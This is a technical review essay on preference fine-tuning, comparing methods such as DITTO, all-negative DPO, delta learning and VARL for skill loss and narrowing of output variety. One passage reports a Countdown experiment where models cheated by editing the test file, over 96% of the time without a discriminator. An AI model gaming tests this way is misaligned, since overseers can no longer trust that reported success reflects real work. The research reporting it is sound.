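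One argument for carry-over is that a student's bad habits, such as wordiness, invented facts and verbal tics, recur across prompts and persist in weaker form during training. Penalising a habit on the training prompts should therefore reduce it on unseen prompts too. By this argument, variety among the negatives matters less than whether they contain the student's actual errors. The argument assumes that the student's answers are almost always worse than the teacher's, which is reasonable when a small model learns from GPT-5-Chat but not when the student already writes good emails.

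In DITTO's ablation, by contrast, drawing all the samples at the start lowered the win rate from 70.1% to 57.3%. The most likely reason for the difference is the amount of data. A single round of samples from a large set of chat prompts shows the student's habits in many contexts, so features peculiar to one text tend to average out. With seven prompts, the model can learn to avoid seventy particular drafts without learning much about its habits.

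### Losses on tasks outside the demonstrations

Shaikh and colleagues report that models trained with DITTO tend to forget general skills. When asked to write a program, these models often replied that they had no idea how to write code. Training a model on one randomly chosen author's demonstrations lowered the share of HumanEval programming problems it solved on the first attempt from 31% to 13%.

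This is the clearest sign that training on one person's emails can damage behaviour on unrelated prompts. It doesn't show that the negatives were responsible, because Shaikh and colleagues give no HumanEval score for SFT alone. Even without negatives, training repeatedly on seven personal texts until the model fits them closely might teach it to answer every request as that person would, and someone who writes chatty emails may well not know how to program.

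DITTO trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original model intact, so a developer can switch the additions off. When the original model first decided whether each request suited the specialised version, the HumanEval score returned to 31%. This works because programming problems look nothing like the demonstrations. It would help less with a letter of condolence, which resembles the user's emails closely enough to be sent to the specialised version.

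A larger study of lost skills might seem to fill the gap. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a model with four billion parameters on 549 preference pairs about company filings, and repeated the training with eight random seeds. The loss combined a version of DPO that divides log-probabilities by answer length with an SFT term. Yuan then measured three tasks with 160 test items each:

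| Task | Before (%) | After (%) | In the preference pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three details from a filing | 97.5 | 97.0 | No |
| Write a structured call to a software tool | 98.8 | 95.2 | Yes |
| Sort a request into one of five categories | 93.8 | 63.6 | No |

Scores on sorting requests fell sharply with every seed, to between 49% and 77%. Many of the errors were invented categories in the correct format, such as a label made from the words "total revenues" and a date. The model had learned the five real categories in an earlier round of SFT, so preference training damaged an existing skill that was missing from the preference pairs. Extraction was also missing from the pairs, but the model retained that skill. Yuan suggests that sorting suffered because its one-label answers were least like the long prose that the pairs favoured, though three tasks are too few to establish this.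 The extraction items also shared companies and sections with the training data, which may have helped preserve performance on them.

The rejected answers were made by editing existing text rather than by sampling from the model. In 378 of the 549 pairs, GPT-4o-mini took a long answer, removed its numbers, dates and references, and cut it to about half its length. In the other 171, a program replaced the name of the correct tool with a wrong one. This method ensured that the labels were correct, but it also made the rejected answers easy to recognise. Training reduced the per-token probability of the rejected answers by a factor of over a million, on a geometric average, while the preferred answers stayed about as likely as before.

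The study is consistent with the third view, since the model lost an untrained skill when trained with correct labels and a strong downward push. It also shows that an SFT term can hold the preferred answers steady without protecting other tasks. But the SFT term trained the model to write long prose, which could have disturbed sorting, a task that needs a single label. Sorting accuracy had already dropped by 8.6 points after 20 steps, when the gap between preferred and rejected answers was still small. Yuan does not attribute the damage to either part of the loss, and proposes a run without the SFT term. A run with only the SFT term would be just as informative, because it would show how much damage training on the preferred answers causes on its own.

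### The comparison nobody has made

The evidence lacks a test that trains on the same demonstrations with and without negatives and scores both models on unrelated prompts. Ye and colleagues had both versions but tested them on general chat. Shaikh and colleagues tested programming but reported only the version with negatives. Wiliński and colleagues compared SFT with and without a later all-negative stage, but their held-out cases came from the same kinds of prompt as the training data.

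A small experiment could test this. For each of DITTO's 20 authors, a developer could train a model with SFT, then continue training one copy with SFT and another with all-negative DPO. Both copies would then solve mathematics and programming problems, respond to unsafe requests, and write letters for occasions that the demonstrations never covered. Because longer training usually causes more forgetting, it would be fairer to compare copies that imitate the author equally well on held-out emails than copies trained for the same number of steps.

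HumanEval alone would be too small to detect modest differences reliably. It has 164 problems, so a score near 31% has a standard error of about 3.6 points. The drop to 13% is far too large to be chance, but a five-point difference between SFT and DPO for one author could easily be noise. Averaging over 20 authors would reduce that noise, and comparing them would show whether the damage depends on whose writing the model imitates.

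A further run could test whether a preference for short answers carries over. The developer would keep only drafts about as long as their paired emails, so that length no longer separates winners from losers. If proofs became shorter after ordinary all-negative training but not after this version, the model would have learned to prefer short answers from the emails and applied that preference to mathematics. If proofs became shorter in both versions and after SFT alone, the demonstrations themselves would be the cause, and removing the negatives would not help.

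## Whether the range of outputs narrows

A model can learn to write a good eighth email and still write almost the same email every time. This loss of variety is called mode collapse, and the three views lead to different predictions about it. On the first view, the model ends up as varied as the demonstrator. On the second, it loses good answers in styles the demonstrator never uses. On the third, training takes probability away from the model's samples, and that probability moves to the answers that were already most likely (the squeezing effect), so variety shrinks even if every label is right.

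Kirk and colleagues found early evidence in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) that reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries less varied, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. It made no meaningful difference to instruction following, according to Skobelev, Fithian and Han's summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026).

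### Measuring variety

One common measure of how varied a model's answers are is the average distance between the embeddings of all pairs of answers to one prompt. An embedding is a vector that represents a text and lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. The average is 0 if the answers all mean the same and near 1 if they have little in common.

The Vendi score converts similarities into an effective number of different answers, or modes. For $K$ answers, one puts the similarities between them in a $K \times K$ matrix, divides it by $K$ and finds its eigenvalues $v_1, \dots, v_K$, which add up to one. The score is

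$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i v_i \log v_i\Big)$$

Sixteen identical drafts score 1, and sixteen unrelated drafts score 16. If the drafts form two unrelated groups of eight identical texts, the score is 2 and the average distance is 64/120, or 0.53.

Neither measure accounts for the quality of the answers. Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem sixteen times, giving eight identical correct answers and eight unrelated mistakes. The average distance is 0.77. If training makes all sixteen answers the same correct one, the distance falls to zero, even though the model has lost only mistakes. Measuring distance among the correct answers alone avoids this problem, since in this example it is zero both before and after training.

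### Where the Olmo 3 models lost variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced how the variety of outputs changed during the training of Olmo 3, a family of language models with public weights and data. They tested 13 checkpoints, each with seven billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions of value. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt and compared only the final answers, not any written reasoning.

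The checkpoints belong to three lineages that share one base model. Think was trained with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Instruct went through the same three stages with broader data. RL-Zero skipped SFT and DPO. The table shows the change in average embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's average distance.

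| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The effective number of modes fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. On story prompts, Think's outputs became more similar in meaning even as their wording became more varied. The embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so counting different words would have missed the narrowing.

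Karouzos and colleagues then measured how much of the loss remained when they compared only correct answers. On IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, 83% remained. The share was 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on MBPP (a set of short programming problems) and less than 10% on HumanEval. So most of the loss on IFEval was real narrowing, while nearly all of the loss on HumanEval came from removing errors.

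Real narrowing reduces the benefit of sampling several answers and taking the most frequent one, a common way to raise accuracy. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, this method added 24 points to the base model's accuracy but only 0.4 points to Think's, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time and partly because its sixteen answers to each problem were nearly the same.

In both full lineages, the largest loss of variety came from SFT, which uses no negatives. But the table understates the effect of DPO because it measures each loss against the base model. Think had 38% of the base model's variety left when DPO began, and DPO removed about a tenth of that. Instruct had 62% left, and DPO removed more than a third of it.

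Karouzos and colleagues suggest two reasons why DPO did little to narrow Think's range of outputs. The simpler and more convincing one is that Think had little variety left to lose. The other is that both answers in each pair were close to what the model already wrote, which is doubtful because other models had written both.

The comparison between lineages has two other weaknesses. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, so its 38% loss is the net result of a steep fall and a partial recovery. RL-Zero may have kept 93% of its variety because training changed it little. Its variants solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems, about the same as the base model's 56%.

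### Faithful copies of narrow demonstrations

SFT might narrow a model's answers by its nature, or it might copy demonstrations that are themselves narrow. Skobelev and colleagues tested this by comparing the model with the people it was supposed to imitate. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)^2$$

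The model's collision probability divided by the target's measures how varied the model is relative to the target. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the target, a higher ratio means it is too narrow, and a lower ratio means it is too varied. The difference between the two collision probabilities is provably at most the square root of the KL divergence from target to model, so a model that copies its demonstrator closely must be about as varied as the demonstrator.

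Researchers fine-tuned four small models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Before training, three of the four gave too narrow a range of answers, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model came within 10% of the human level on every survey. But a little training could move a model further from the human level. The fourth model started closest to it, but its ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before recovering.

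SFT can also leave a model too varied. When Skobelev and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial language, the models trained on the least data were more varied than the language itself, because they had started with their probability spread widely. Most of the models trained on more data were not varied enough. On programming problems, two of the four language models were too varied before fine-tuning, and SFT reduced their variety towards the human level.

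These results suggest that Think lost variety at the SFT stage largely because its two teachers supplied a narrow range of answers. Comparing Think with its teachers as well as with the base model would test this. The surveys also had many people answer the same question, so SFT had repeated demonstrations for each one. The first view depends on this repetition, which is missing when there are seven emails on seven different tasks.

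### Pairs labelled by who wrote them

The DPO data for Olmo 3 relied on delta learning, which Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. The larger of two models writes the preferred answer and the smaller one writes the rejected answer, and nobody compares them. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on these models, Think's 200,000 pairs match answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from Qwen3 0.6B. Further SFT on the larger model's answers had made Olmo worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it. Instruct's data added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models, so Instruct's 23-point loss does not measure the effect of delta learning alone.

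Like all-negative labelling, delta learning labels an answer by its source, but its rejected answers come from a third model rather than the model in training. That third model is much weaker, so few of its answers should be preferred and there are fewer false negatives. However, the downward pushes don't cancel on average at the first step, whereas they do with fresh samples from the model in training. The pairs also stay fixed while the model changes.

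Geng and colleagues started with a model that used 5.9 bold section headings per answer on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on fixed pairs, in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two, raised it to 81.1, and the model made nearly every word a heading. The answer with more headings won in every pair, and no pair had a losing answer with too many. If the losers had been fresh samples from the model, answers with 81 headings would have lost to answers with three.

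Geng and colleagues also tested a setup close to all-negative labelling with a poor demonstrator. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer the answers of a three-billion-parameter Llama model to its own. Its average over eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 63.2, while SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. They measured quality, not variety, but the result suggests that a single round of marking a model's own better answers as worse need not do much damage.

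With only two authors, habits of style can reveal which answer is preferred. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well one such habit predicts the label. If a feature appears in a share $s_w$ of preferred answers and $s_l$ of rejected ones, guessing from that feature alone is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|s_w - s_l|$$

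A simple classifier that used only formatting, not length, scored a preferred answer above a rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another. DPO on data from single pairs of models lowered a small Olmo model's average score by 0.14 points, while data from many models with a judge raised it by 4.80. Drawing answers from nine models without a judge improved on the single pairs for three of the four models tested. All-negative labelling has the same weakness as single pairs because its answers always come from the same two sources, although one of them changes during training.

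### Why a KL penalty doesn't preserve variety

The KL penalty keeps a model near its reference, but this may not prevent collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, under this penalty, the best model gives every answer a probability above zero if the reference does, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. The proof doesn't rule out collapse, because the model could still put nearly all its probability on a few answers and give each of the others a tiny one, such as one in a trillion.

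GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, calculate how uneven the best model can be. For two answers A and B,

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{\,(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

A reward gap of 0.1 between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by 2.7 at β = 0.1, and by about 22,000 at β = 0.01. If the rewards are equal, the odds match those in the reference model, so a good answer that the reference model seldom gives remains rare.

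*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attributes part of the loss of variety to the usual direction of the KL penalty, which favours concentrating on a few answers. GX-Chen and colleagues find that the strength of the penalty and the size of the reward gaps matter more than the direction, and that reversing it is not enough. Their remedy, MARA, raises the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives, by just enough to make them as likely as a common good answer. They report that it increased variety with no loss of quality in tests on language models and molecule-design models.

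Small differences can also grow without any reward gap between good answers. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse training that simply maximises average reward. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and its reward exceeds the current average by $a_i$, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Two equally good answers have the same $a$, so as long as $a$ is positive, the more common one pulls further ahead. This drift depends on there being worse answers and slows as they disappear, although Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable. They propose dividing each reward by how often the outcome occurs. If 12 of 16 correct solutions use one method and 4 use another, the rewards become 1.33 and 4, which favours the rarer method.

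### Penalising only verified errors

If lowering the probability of a model's own samples were enough to narrow its range of outputs, training that does only this should narrow it most. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, using mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They compared a run that only raised the probability of correct samples with one that only lowered the probability of wrong samples. The table gives the percentage of test problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in one attempt, and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts. The second percentage falls if the model loses unusual but correct approaches.

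| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Correct samples only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong samples only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| Both, with a standard method (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 |

Training on wrong samples alone improved accuracy almost as much as training on both correct and wrong samples, with no drop in accuracy over 256 attempts. The model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability, also stayed close to its original level, but it fell sharply when the model was trained on correct samples alone.

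Zhu and colleagues explain that penalising an error moves probability to tokens that were already likely, as in the squeezing effect, and that training stops once the model stops making errors. By contrast, raising the probability of a correct sample lowers the probability of every alternative, including other correct ones.

The first part of this explanation cannot account for the difference. Zhu and colleagues define one loss as the negative of the total probability of correct answers, and the other as the total probability of wrong answers. The two totals add up to one, so the losses differ only by a constant and have the same gradient. With unlimited fresh samples, the two runs would have been identical.

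The difference must therefore come from practical details, such as drawing only eight samples per problem and taking several training steps on each batch. If the model already solves a problem every time, training on correct samples still raises the probability of whichever solutions were drawn, and over many batches this random drift can leave the model producing only one of them. Training on wrong samples makes no update on that problem because there are none to train on, so the variety remains.

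This is good evidence that lowering the probability of samples need not narrow a model's range of outputs. It applies only partly to all-negative labelling, which also penalises correct samples and keeps penalising samples after the model stops making errors. Each all-negative pair also raises the probability of one particular text, the demonstration, and in this experiment the loss of variety accompanied training that raised probabilities.

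### A discriminator that keeps up with the model

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine all-negative labels with a check on correctness, in a method called VARL. As in GAIL, the model trains by reinforcement learning against a discriminator, but with the reward

$$R(y) = \begin{cases} D(y) & \text{if } y \text{ passes the check} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

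where $D(y)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote $y$. The check acts as a gate, so a wrong answer earns nothing however human it looks.

The discriminator's score affects the reward only for correct answers, so the discriminator needs to train only on samples that have passed the check. All its negatives are then correct answers, which in PU terms means a class prior α of 1. On the second view, every one of these negative labels is a mistake. These mistakes do little harm in VARL because the check determines which answers are correct, and the discriminator only influences which of the correct answers the model favors.

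In one experiment, the model fixed bugs in Python programs, with 22,000 human fixes as demonstrations. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as the human ones. Training on the check alone also produced accurate fixes, but the model tended to rewrite whole programs.

In another experiment the model wrote stories. No program can check a story, so during training a language model judged whether it was better than a human story. A different and stronger judge was used for the final test, where VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training only on the first judge's verdicts did slightly better, but the stories were much more alike, and more than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. Damani and colleagues measured variety by labelling 200 stories for 15 features such as genre and pacing. This measures variety across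 a collection of stories, whereas the Olmo study compared answers to the same prompt.

A discriminator can penalise repetition, as the ominous stories show. For a given feature, the ideal discriminator's score is the human share divided by the sum of the human and model shares. If 10% of human stories and 50% of the model's are ominous, an ominous story scores 0.1/0.6, or 0.17, and any other story scores 0.9/1.4, or 0.64. The model therefore gets almost four times as much reward for a story that isn't ominous. Once only 10% of its stories are ominous, both kinds score 0.5 and the model no longer gains by avoiding ominous ones. This works only if the discriminator keeps training on current samples, because an old one would keep rewarding whatever used to be rare in the model's outputs.

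The same reasoning applies to DPO on all-negative pairs. Suppose the user thanks the reader in 60% of emails and the model does so in 20% of its drafts. Only the user's email contains thanks in 48% of pairs, and only the model's draft does in 8%, so the labels favour thanks by six to one. If the pairs never change, exact training at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of thanks by 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, and the model thanks the reader in nearly every email. With fresh samples, the labels reverse before that happens, and by the time 90% of drafts contain thanks, they favour leaving it out by six to one.

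Negatives can protect the variety of a model's outputs, as long as they are recent samples from that model. DITTO and SPIN keep drawing new samples during training, but SODA never does, so it can't correct a loss of variety this way.

VARL corrected itself in this way on a version of the Countdown puzzles that let the model cheat by editing the test file. Cheating began to spread around step 30, then fell to 1% by the end, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it. About 10% of the demonstrations also contained cheating, so a perfect copy of the demonstrator would have cheated more often than VARL did. With the check and a KL penalty but no discriminator, the model cheated more than 96% of the time at every penalty strength that Damani and colleagues tried.

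Retraining the discriminator can make training unstable. When the discriminator received whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely as the model and discriminator adapted to each other. Training was steadier when the discriminator received short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead.

### Keeping several good answers

Some preference methods are designed to keep more than one good answer. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe two earlier approaches in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*. DivPO factors variety into the choice of preferred answer, and tie-aware versions of DPO let two similarly good answers count as equal.

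Their own method trains agents that act in several steps, such as shopping on a website. It returns to a point partway through a successful attempt, tries other actions from there and records which of them succeed. As in DPO, it trains the model to favor successful actions over failed ones. For two successful actions, it instead sets a target ratio between their probabilities, by default the square root of their ratio in the reference model. If one successful action is four times as likely as another in the reference model, the target is two to one, so the rarer action becomes more likely relative to the other but can remain the less likely of the two.

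Ko and colleagues report that their method produces more successes and more distinct successful routes than DPO, DivPO or the tie-aware methods on BabyAI and two other benchmarks. But the method requires knowing which actions succeeded. All-negative labelling lacks that information, so it cannot set a target ratio between the user's email and a good draft until the good drafts have been identified.

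### Demonstrations, loss or negatives

The demonstrations probably explain most of the narrowing in the Olmo models. SFT removed far more variety than DPO in one lineage and clearly more in the other, and Skobelev and colleagues found that SFT can restore variety when the demonstrations have it. The loss function is probably the second largest cause, because a low β turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability, and fixed pairs provide no signal when the model has gone too far.

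The evidence that the negatives themselves reduce variety is weaker. Zhu and colleagues preserved variety when training on negatives alone, and VARL increased it by labelling correct samples as negatives. Old negatives and negatives from another model are riskier, because they keep pushing in one direction whatever the model now writes. None of these experiments measured variety under all-negative DPO, so this ranking of causes is an inference from related methods.

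If the user with seven emails gets ten drafts of a new email that are nearly the same, the most likely cause is again the demonstrations. Seven emails from one person contain little variety, and removing the negatives would not add any. More emails would help, especially several different answers to the same task.
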